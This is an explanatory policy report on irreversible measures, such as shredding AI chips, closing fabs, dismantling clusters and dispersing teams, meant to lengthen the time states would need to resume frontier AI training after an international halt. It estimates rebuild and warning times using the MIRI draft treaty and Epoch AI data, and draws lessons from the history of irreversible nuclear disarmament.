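# Irreversible measures to lengthen the time needed to rebuild frontier AI

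## What would have to be rebuilt after a halt to frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer makes one in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. Some researchers and campaigners want states to halt such runs by international agreement because they fear that a system much smarter than people would escape human control. If a halt collapsed, the danger would depend partly on how long states needed to regain the ability to train such models, which would depend on what they had done with their chips, factories and teams during the halt.

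Irreversible measures are meant to slow any return to frontier AI after a halt, such as by shredding AI chips where a milder agreement would lock them away. No state has adopted such a measure for AI. Arms control has a long record of comparable steps, involving missiles, centrifuges, chemical weapons factories and whole weapons programs, and much of what can be said about measures for AI comes from that record.

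*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete example of a halt. It is a draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The treaty sets specific numerical limits on what states may do, so one can work out what hardware would be left if the agreement ended.

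### What a frontier training run needs

The central input is the AI chip, a processor specialized for training and running AI models. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, performs up to 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

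A chip needs memory close to its processor to make use of its speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it takes 25 H100s to hold it, and training adds working data several times that size. Since no single chip can hold the whole model, the chips must constantly exchange results through fast links and switches, called the interconnect. Chips joined in this way form a cluster. If the links are slow, most of the chips sit idle, waiting for data.

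A cluster also needs a building with power and cooling. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. Scher and colleagues consider data centers of that size hard to hide because of their physical footprint and electricity demand.

Data centers get their chips from factories called fabs, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips. The most advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. If a state has lost its chips, these fabs and machines matter more than anything else on the list, though they matter little while it still has them.

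The remaining inputs are harder to seize. Skilled people run the fabs and design the training runs, and part of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people and teams gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier AI research. The other inputs are algorithms, which are the methods for turning computing operations into capability, and the stored weights of trained models. Both are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and developers have released the weights of many strong models to the public.

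An agreement can remove chips (with their attached memory), interconnect, power and cooling equipment, fabs and fab tools. It can also scatter people, though they keep much of what they know. It cannot recall published algorithms or weights. A state that restarts after a halt would need to replace hardware, but it would begin with at least the knowledge available when the halt began, which should make the second build faster than the first.

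Better algorithms also reduce how much hardware has to be replaced. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen about threefold each year. Some single advances did more. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. If the trend continued during a halt, a state that had destroyed two thirds of its chips could train models as capable as before after one year. If it had destroyed nine tenths, this would take about two years. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as limiting hardware.

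### Rebuild time, breakout time, warning time, irreversibility

Four terms recur in this subject, and people sometimes use the first two as synonyms. An imaginary state that has switched off its chips and stored them in a warehouse can illustrate all four.

Rebuild time is the time from a decision to restart until a state can again carry out a frontier training run. If the state needs four months to bring its chips back, reinstall them and reconnect the network, its rebuild time is four months.

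For Iran's nuclear program, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, it means the time from breaking or leaving an agreement to having the prohibited system. If the imaginary state leaves the agreement on the day it decides to restart, takes four months to get its cluster running, and then trains for three months, its breakout time is seven months.

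Warning time is the rebuild time left after other states notice the restart. If rebuilding takes four months and satellites detect the trucks at the warehouse after one, other states have three months to protest, impose sanctions, intervene or restart their own programs. If they noticed only after four months, they would have no warning time.

A measure is more irreversible the more time, money and visible effort it takes to undo. A technician can plug a cable back in within minutes, whereas the owner of a shredded chip has to get a new one from a fab. Shredding chips can still be undone in this way as long as the fab exists.

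### How the MIRI agreement would halt training

The draft is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto over the decisions of its technical body. The halt would last, potentially for decades, until researchers had shown they could build such systems safely. People could keep using existing models.

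Nobody can tell in advance how capable a model will be, so the draft limits the number of operations used to train it. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) would be free of oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, hand over its code and data for review, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, training would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

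To address the problem of stored weights, a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. States could hardly stop people from running the ones whose weights are public, but they could stop large-scale improvement of them.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. They deliberately set the limits low to provide a buffer against better algorithms.

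People could evade the limits on training by training in secret, so the draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and private individuals rarely own so many. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit. Machines in different places would count as one group if their combined links carried more than 25 gigabits per second, a rule meant to catch people who join several small clusters into a large one. The limit also covers memory, with a ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount that 16 H100s carry. That is too little to hold the trillion-weight model described earlier.

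The table shows how long hardware at the limit would take to reach each training threshold at full theoretical speed. Real training runs often achieve half that speed or less, and would then take at least twice as long.

| Training threshold | Rule in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and approval required above this | About 1 week | Under 2 minutes |
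| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for further training of older models | About 10 weeks | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for new models | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

Scher and colleagues are willing to leave small clusters alone because an illegal run on one would take years, as the column for 16 H100s shows. The problem is a data center of the size in the last column, which could break the agreement's central limit in an afternoon. The draft would allow it to stay where it is, in private hands, running older models under inspection.

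Crossing 10^24 FLOP is a long way from building a superintelligence, and nobody knows how many operations that would take. But the same data center, running at half speed, could complete a run a hundred times over the limit in only about three and a half weeks. For a state that still has such clusters, rebuild time is close to zero, and breakout time is little more than the time needed to prepare and carry out the training.

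Scher and colleagues concede that a country that decided to flout the agreement might move quickly and leave others little time to stop it, while a country whose chips and chip supply chain had been "decommissioned" might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Their proposal still keeps the hardware, partly to preserve the use of existing AI and partly because they doubt that states would accept stricter terms. They hope that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce, would be enough.

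That may be right while the agreement holds. Inspectors can report a forbidden run, but the inspections end when the agreement does. Scher and colleagues list ways it could end, including leaders coming to fear a rival's secret project and deciding to build superintelligence first. The figure of a decade is also a rough guess, and it assumes that both the chips and the industry that makes them are gone. If states destroyed the chips but kept the fabs, rebuilding would presumably take much less time.

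### Four ways to make the rebuild longer

The irreversible measures fall into four families, according to the input they attack.

A state whose AI chips have been destroyed has to make or buy new ones before it can restart, while a state with chips in cold storage (switched off and under seal) only has to reinstall them. Scher and colleagues mention destroying all stockpiles as an alternative to their own plan of gathering chips in monitored sites, but don't recommend it. Some campaigners for a halt do recommend it, and suggest that governments compensate the owners.

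Restricting chip fabrication limits how fast replacement chips could arrive. States could close the most advanced fabs, limit their output or control the EUV machines they depend on. Campaigners who want to eliminate the chips generally want the leading fabs shut too, but the MIRI draft would let production continue and track every new chip.

Dismantling large clusters would leave a state with chips but without the halls, power supply and interconnect needed to use them for a large training run. Political demands have been milder. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centers, which would leave existing clusters running. The MIRI draft would instead concentrate chips at a few large sites, which inspectors can watch more easily than many small ones.

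Dispersing teams is meant to make tacit knowledge harder to recover. If the engineers who run a fab or a large training run move to other work, a state that restarts has to assemble and train new teams, whatever hardware it owns. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research that would achieve some of this dispersal, and some campaigners would add surveillance of former industry workers to detect a secret restart.

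### Where governments stand in late 2026

Any such agreement would depend on the United States and China, which held repeated talks about AI in 2026. They discussed guardrails in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, during their regular trade consultations, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

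The Washington summit later that month brought two modest results: a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name of the dialogue says nothing about the systems that MIRI wants to prevent.)

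The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

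None of these understandings requires either country to declare, cap or destroy any chips. Chips have come up between the two countries mainly as goods for sale. Stan observed that the chips Washington had licensed for sale were still not selling in September.

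## How to estimate rebuild time and warning

Shredding chips, closing fabs and scattering engineers have different costs and can fail in different ways. All are meant to delay rebuilding, so it is natural to compare them by how many months of delay each would add. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the uncertainty is in the inputs.

### The slowest chain

A state that restarts needs chips, a hall with power and cooling, and a team that can manage a large training run. It can pursue all three at once. Installing the chips, wiring the interconnect and testing the cluster have to wait until everything else is there. That gives

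rebuild time = longest of (chips, hall, team) + installation

Suppose the chips take six months to arrive, the hall takes seven months to build and the team takes four months to assemble. Installation starts once all three are ready and takes another five months, so the rebuild time is 7 + 5 = 12 months. If a treaty had scattered the engineers so that the team took six months to assemble, the rebuild would still take twelve months, because the hall would still take seven. Delaying the chips by three months, to nine, would add only two months, because they would otherwise have arrived a month before the hall was finished.

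So delays to tasks done in parallel don't add up. If closed fabs stretched the wait for chips to 20 months, the rebuild would take 25 months, and it would hardly matter whether the state still had its old hall. But reopening a fab, making the chips and installing them must happen one after another. If that sequence is the slowest part of the rebuild, each month added to any of its steps makes the whole rebuild a month longer.

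Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have analyzed nuclear programs this way. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a state that wants its first few bombs as soon as possible and an opponent with limited means who wants to delay them as long as possible. The opponent has to assume that the state will replan around any obstacle. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues) describes how the state could switch to a faster but more expensive production technology or move resources to the critical tasks. For AI, a measure likewise delays a state only for as long as the quickest way around it takes. For example, closing the fabs for two years adds little delay if the state can smuggle in enough chips in three months.

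### From rebuild time to warning

Warning time (rebuild time minus detection time) helps other states only if it is longer than the time they need to respond. If a rebuild takes twelve months and is detected after three, other states have nine months of warning, which is enough for sanctions that take six months to take effect but not for sanctions that take ten.

How much a delay adds to warning time also depends on where in the schedule it falls. Suppose nobody notices a restart until construction crews arrive. A measure that forces the state to spend three extra months recruiting in secret before then postpones both discovery and completion, so the warning time stays the same. Three extra months of construction would add three months of warning.

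A longer rebuild time doesn't help other states if they respond to a violation by rebuilding their own clusters and the treaty left them as short of hardware as the violator. They need the same twelve months, so they finish behind the violator by however long they took to notice the violation and decide to respond.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses a related rule. Its guidance, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The agency assumes the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts. The equivalent for AI would be a state that had a finished data hall and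 a trained team and lacked only chips. Read literally, the rule leaves little or no time to respond if inspectors use all the time allowed.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and explicitly includes the leader's response. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. In the paper's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats a year in, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. Neither country's models improve during the pause, but both countries accumulate computing capacity. Detecting the cheating after ten months would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

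Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. In the scenario, computing capacity doubles every six months, faster than in recent data, so the real window would probably shrink more slowly. The scenario also has nobody giving up hardware during the pause. A cap on new chips would slow or stop the shrinking, and destroying hardware would add rebuild time before the catch-up time.

Detection time is the hardest number to estimate. Scher and colleagues think large data centers are hard to hide, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rogue ones would be difficult to find and recommends tracking the chips instead. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, provides some evidence by tracking AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In September 2026, its map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent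 of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. Governments have better satellites and can also spy, but they would be looking for data centers that people were trying to hide.

### How fast fabs refill a destroyed stock

The wait for chips depends mostly on the fabs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had grown roughly sixfold. The total stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold growth in capacity over a year as of November, so the stock is probably close to 40 million at the end of 2026. These estimates are based on sales and include chips that buyers have received but not yet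 installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the typical error at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Call the stock on the day of destruction S, and suppose it would otherwise grow by a factor g each year, to S × g^t after t years. The fabs would then have added S × (g^t − 1). If states destroy a fraction f of the stock and the fabs carry on as before, the stock after t years is what survived plus what the fabs added:

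S × (1 − f) + S × (g^t − 1) = S × (g^t − f)

This equals S again when g^t = 1 + f, so the refill time is

t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g) years

If states destroy nine tenths of the chips and the stock triples each year, t is 0.642 / 1.099 = 0.58 years, or seven months. With Epoch AI's newest growth factor, 2.5, t is 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. The 2.5 refers to sales, but once sales have grown steadily for a few years, the stock grows at nearly the same rate. With Epoch's older estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, t is six and a half months.

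If the agreement also closed the fabs, the state would first have to reopen them and then wait for the first chips to come off the line. Reopened fabs would at best resume their old output. When a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the fabs produce new chips at a yearly rate of ln(2.5), or 0.92, times the existing stock, so the formula becomes

t = restart time + production time + f / ln(g)

The last column of the table uses placeholder values of twelve months to restart and four months to make and package the first chips. The restart time would depend on whether the owners had mothballed the machines or scrapped them.

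| Share of chips destroyed | Fabs on trend, g = 3 | Fabs on trend, g = 2.5 | Fabs closed, then back at old output, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 23 months |
| 90% | 7.0 months | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| 99% | 7.5 months | 9.0 months | 29 months |
| 100% | 7.6 months | 9.1 months | 29 months |

If fab output stays on trend, destroying the last tenth of the world's AI chips adds only about three weeks to the rebuild time. Even if states destroyed every chip, the fabs would replace them all within one doubling time.

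The refill also begins on the day of destruction, even if no one has decided to restart. If fabs kept running and owners kept the new chips during a five-year halt, the stock at the end would be 99 percent of what it would have been without any destruction. Destroying chips therefore lengthens a later rebuild only if the agreement also stops production of new chips or removes them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar argument about Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China could destroy each other's data centers after a violation. It argues that the violator could quickly rebuild unless the fabs were destroyed too, and that in a future with billions of robots, the robots would also have to be destroyed because they could build new fabs.

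### A restart needs less than the old stock

The formula gives the time needed to return to the old level of compute, but frontier AI development could restart with less. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and destroys nine tenths of them, the remaining 4 million are enough for forty clusters of 100,000. Each cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under three hours. The leading developers didn't need the whole stock before the destruction either, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of it probably goes elsewhere.

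Today's largest sites are bigger. The largest data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months. If that trend continues, the record would be around 1.5 million at the end of 2026, and the surviving 4 million H100-equivalents would still fill two sites of that size.

The remaining chips would not be evenly spread. Epoch's import data suggest that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If each country's capacity were cut by 90 percent, the United States would have nearly 3 million H100-equivalents left and China about 400,000. China could still train large models, but it could not fill one record-sized site without new chips. How fast it could get them would depend on its own fabs and on who would sell to it,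 so an estimate has to calculate the time to replace chips separately for each state.

States would have to destroy more than 99.7 percent of the world's AI chips to leave too few for one cluster of 100,000. At that point, errors in counting the stock would matter more than the percentage in the treaty. The shortage would not last if the fabs were still running. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 100,000 every four to five days.

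For a single cluster, the relevant time is how long the first chips take to arrive. In the closed-fab example, they take 16 months, all spent on restarting the fab and producing the chips. Few measured production times are available for AI chips. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in the fab before other plants package the finished processors with stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* in March 2026 that packaging and memory, not the processors themselves, held back AI chip output in 2025. A state that reopened its fabs could end up with processors it had no way to package.

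### How long a data center takes

The time needed to build a data center hall is easier to estimate, because construction leaves traces that outsiders can date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures of about 4 months for the fastest frontier data center completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A gigawatt can power about seven clusters of 100,000 H100s each, since a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.

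The four-month record seems to be Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor report, quotes xAI as saying that it finished in 122 days after being told the job would take 24 months. xAI already had a building for the cluster, a former Electrolux factory. The 12-month figure is for its successor, Colossus 2, which Quartz (2026) describes as the fastest of five gigawatt sites due that year.

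Other sites take longer, from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large projects on Epoch's map, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network take 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. The five months for installation in the example above come from this assumption, though xAI finished the whole Colossus project in less time.

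Finke uses the construction times to decide how much notice a state should have to give before leaving an agreement. If a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a frontier run and starts building a data center, members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke therefore recommends a notice period of four months, the time the fastest completed build took. Members who want to respond to a violation by restarting legally would have to wait those four months first. The notice period adds four months of warning for everyone else when a member gives notice before restarting, but none when a member violates the agreement secretly.

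### Crash programs and better algorithms

Commercial schedules are a poor guide to what a government could do in an emergency. xAI built Colossus in a sixth of the quoted time just to beat its competitors. A state that feared losing a race to superintelligence could take over factories and power plants, ignore permits and pay several suppliers for the same part. It is therefore safer to plan around the fastest builds than the average ones. But the fastest builds relied on an industry that was already making chips, transformers and cooling equipment in volume. After a ten-year halt, much of that industry might be gone, and even a crash program could be slower than xAI was in 2024.

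Better algorithms would also shorten the rebuild time. Suppose states destroyed nine tenths of the chips, but fab output stayed on its trend of growing 2.5-fold a year. The world would regain its previous ability to train models in a little over eight months if algorithms stood still, and in about five and a half months if they kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Finke expects algorithmic progress to continue under an agreement that limits only the computing used in training.

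A ban on using new algorithms would not fully solve the problem, because researchers could still discover them. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a state that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once. Its first training run on rebuilt hardware could then produce an AI well ahead of any from before the halt, even with far fewer chips.

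## Irreversibility as a principle of nuclear disarmament

A state that gives up its nuclear weapons still knows how to build them, just as a state that halts frontier AI would still have its algorithms. Since the 1990s, diplomats have responded to this problem by calling for "irreversible" nuclear disarmament. They have never agreed on what the word means, and most of the detailed thinking about it has come from analysts outside the negotiations.

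### How irreversibility became a stated aim

The principle of irreversibility comes from arms reduction talks between Washington and Moscow. The two countries first applied it to the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, according to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a study from the Vienna research center VCDNP. They later extended it to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a nuclear explosion possible.

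In 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to negotiate START III, a treaty that would have limited each side to 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. Their joint statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), linked the destruction of warheads to "the irreversibility of deep reductions". No earlier strategic arms agreement had covered the destruction of warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists summary. The two countries never concluded START III.

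By then the idea was also spreading among members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members meet every five years to review the treaty. The treaty itself doesn't mention irreversibility, but the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) does, in a list of 13 practical steps toward disarmament. The fifth step, a single sentence, applies "the principle of irreversibility" to nuclear disarmament and related arms control, without explaining how.

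The members went a little further in 2010, when they adopted a 64-point action plan. Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2021), a diplomatic working paper, traces the plan's wording on irreversibility. Action 2 commits all members, with or without nuclear weapons, to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations. Action 17 encourages them to support binding arrangements to verify the "irreversible removal" of fissile material that the nuclear-weapon states no longer need for military purposes. Action 18 encourages states to dismantle or convert the plants that make fissile material, but does not use the word "irreversible".

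Article 4 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) has the strongest wording. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons out of operation at once and submit a plan within 60 days for the "verified and irreversible elimination" of its whole weapons program. It must also eliminate or irreversibly convert every facility related to nuclear weapons. The state would have up to ten years to destroy its weapons, according to the campaign group ICAN. The treaty doesn't name the international authority that would verify the result, and members are still discussing which body it should be, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so Article 4 has not been tried.

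The 2010 plan remains the NPT members' most recent agreement. Their last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026, all failed (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). The final draft in 2026 would only have reaffirmed older commitments, including those of 2000 and 2010. It apparently failed because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear program, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). At the same conference, 39 states, of which only Britain had nuclear weapons, supported Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*.

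### Why no treaty defines it

If "irreversible" means that nobody can ever undo a measure, no disarmament measure qualifies. A looser definition needs a threshold, such as a minimum number of years to rebuild. Any threshold would determine which stocks and plants the nuclear-weapon states had to give up, and they have so far kept that decision for themselves. It could also conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which the NPT guarantees, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. These are probably the main reasons negotiators have left the word undefined.

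Without a definition, governments can endorse the principle and do little about it. Norway and the United Kingdom found that very few national reports explained how the state applied it. Several governments used the word mainly for what other states, such as North Korea or those with the largest arsenals, should do. France was more concrete, reporting that it was irreversibly dismantling its plants for weapons material at Marcoule and Pierrelatte at a total cost of €6 billion, of which it had spent €2 billion by 2015.

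### A scale of cost, time and visibility

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) gave irreversibility a more practical meaning in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study written for the Swiss foreign ministry at VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on treaty verification. They treat irreversibility as a scale of how costly and difficult a measure is to undo. Toward the top of the scale, rearmament would also be slow and visible enough for other states to act.

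The five levels follow the fissile material, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A state can get it by enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to separate the plutonium. It then shapes the metal into a pit, the core of a warhead.

| Level | What the state gives up | What it would have to do to rearm |
|---|---|---|
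| 1 | Assembled warheads, and production of fissile material for weapons | Reassemble warheads around stored pits |
| 2 | The pits as well | Make new pits from remaining stocks |
| 3 | All highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium as well, with inspectors monitoring its nuclear facilities | Produce new material in plants under inspection |
| 4 | All enrichment and reprocessing plants as well, including civilian ones | Build new plants first |
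| 5 | Reactors and all other nuclear facilities as well | Rebuild the whole industry, starting with the mines |

Even at level five, Cliff and colleagues expect that an industrialized state could rearm within about a decade. Some measures that governments have called disablement rank far lower. Those at North Korea's Yongbyon site were meant to delay a restart by about a year.

How much rebuilding time a measure adds depends on what the state has left. If it has a warehouse full of intact pits, demolishing the factory that makes them hardly slows it down. Closing enrichment plants likewise achieves little while a large stock of enriched uranium remains. Destroying AI chips while the fabs keep running has a similar problem, except that in the nuclear case the remaining stock can make the factory unnecessary.

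A state's civilian industry also affects how easily it can rearm. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state with 129 warheads and two enrichment plants, one military and one civilian. At level one, the state closes or converts the military plant. The civilian plant could still produce bomb material by running the same process for longer, so level four includes civilian plants.

The order of the steps also affects how hard disarmament is to reverse. Suppose a state dismantles all its warheads before it starts to dispose of its fissile material and production plants. If a new government decides to rearm a year later, the state will have had only that year to get rid of them. Disposal is slow, so Cliff and colleagues recommend starting it while the warheads still exist.

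They also distinguish irreversibility from verification, though diplomats usually mention the two together. Inspectors can detect a restart, and the fear of detection may deter one, but inspectors cannot prevent it. A state that has destroyed its enrichment plants would have to rebuild them first, with or without inspections.

Later research has mostly kept the idea of a scale. A group of institutes led by King's College London began a larger study in 2022. Elbahtimy has since defined irreversibility as a quality of disarmament that limits a state's capacity to rearm. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper on "unmaking" nuclear weapon complexes, covers the whole system that produces the weapons. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish removing existing weapons and material from restricting the capacity to make more.

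### From a deployed warhead to material that is hard to reuse

A disarming state first takes the warhead off its missile or out of its bomber. An inspector can check that a missile is empty without seeing the inside of a warhead, but can't tell from the empty missile where the warhead went. Crews could put the warhead back within hours or days, even from a distant storage site, so the Non-Aligned group of NPT members refuses to count lower readiness as a substitute for irreversible cuts.

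The next step is dismantlement, in which workers take the explosive package out of the warhead's casing and separate the fissile parts from the high explosives. This can take several weeks per warhead. Reassembly would presumably take about as long if the state still had the fissile parts and an assembly plant. Dismantlement is harder to verify, because inspectors who watch closely enough to confirm that a warhead is real could learn its design. Partly for this reason, the US-Russian treaties up to 2011 limited missiles and bombers but did not require either country to dismantle any warheads. South Africa let inspectors in only after it had taken its bombs apart.

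Matthew Bunn, an American nuclear policy researcher whose work Cliff and colleagues draw on, has suggested a way around the secrecy. Many modern warheads have a hollow pit with a tiny tube through which tritium gas enters. A technician could push steel wire through the tube until the tangle filled the pit. The explosives could then no longer compress the pit enough for a chain reaction. To repair the weapon, its owner would have to take out the pit, cut it open, remove the wire and remanufacture the pit.

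Inspectors could confirm the wire's presence with a gamma-ray image of one square inch of the pit, which would reveal little about the design. The owner could then dismantle the warhead in private and later show inspectors the stuffed pit in a canister. Bunn thought states could disable thousands of warheads this way within weeks. He also wanted independent teams to try to defeat the method first, for example by pulling the wire back out.

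Without such treatment, a pit in storage can go straight back to an assembly plant. Inspectors can count sealed containers and check the seals, but this doesn't prove that the containers hold real pits. Legal safeguards add little protection, because nuclear-weapon states submit material to IAEA inspection voluntarily, and some of their agreements allow them to withdraw it for military use. Non-nuclear states have complained that this contradicts the principle of irreversibility. AI chips in cold storage would pose a similar problem.

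It is fairly easy to make uranium harder to reuse in weapons. Operators blend highly enriched uranium with natural, depleted or slightly enriched uranium until it is fit only for reactor fuel. To reverse this, a state has to enrich the uranium again, and the time needed depends on the capacity of its enrichment plants. The state would have less work to do than one starting with natural uranium, because most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages. Inspectors can measure the uranium before and after blending without learning the shape of the warhead part it came from.

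Plutonium is harder to make unusable for weapons, because nearly every mixture of its isotopes can work in a bomb. Blending it with other plutonium therefore doesn't help, and if it is blended with uranium, a chemical plant can separate the two much more easily than an enrichment plant can restore blended uranium. The US National Academy of Sciences proposed a "spent fuel standard", under which surplus plutonium should become as hard to reuse as the plutonium in used fuel from civilian reactors. A state can meet this standard by burning the plutonium in reactors or by sealing it in glass with highly radioactive waste. The academy argued that going further would add little security as long as a much larger amount of plutonium remained in civilian fuel.

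Recovery would then require a reprocessing plant. A state that already had a working plant could begin fairly soon, but any other state would have to build one first. Once the plutonium is no longer in the form of a pit, inspectors can track it as fuel or waste without seeing the weapon's design. A third option, burial in deep boreholes, protects plutonium from theft, but the state that controls the site could still drill down to it.

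### The uranium sale and the plutonium agreement

The United States and Russia tried to dispose of both materials, with very different results. Under the "Megatons to Megawatts" program, agreed in 1993 and finished in 2013, Russia blended down 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and sold the product to the United States as fuel for power plants. At 25 kilograms per bomb, a common rule of thumb, this was enough for 20,000 bombs. Russia earned money from each delivery, and the uranium it had already blended would have stayed blended if relations had broken down halfway.

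The plutonium agreement of 2000 committed each country to dispose of 34 tonnes. The combined 68 tonnes was enough for about 17,000 warheads, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium*. Cliff and colleagues noted that more than a decade after signing, the two governments had amended the agreement but not carried it out. Plutonium also lacked the commercial appeal of blended uranium, because turning it into reactor fuel or glass requires expensive specialized plants.

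President Putin suspended the plutonium agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its failure to meet its obligations (Reif, in *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). The United States had changed its disposal method without waiting for the Russian approval that the agreement required. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), an analyst's website, calls this a rare case of the United States violating an arms agreement. In the analyst's view, Russia cared little about the plutonium itself but had reason to worry that the United States had disregarded a binding obligation.

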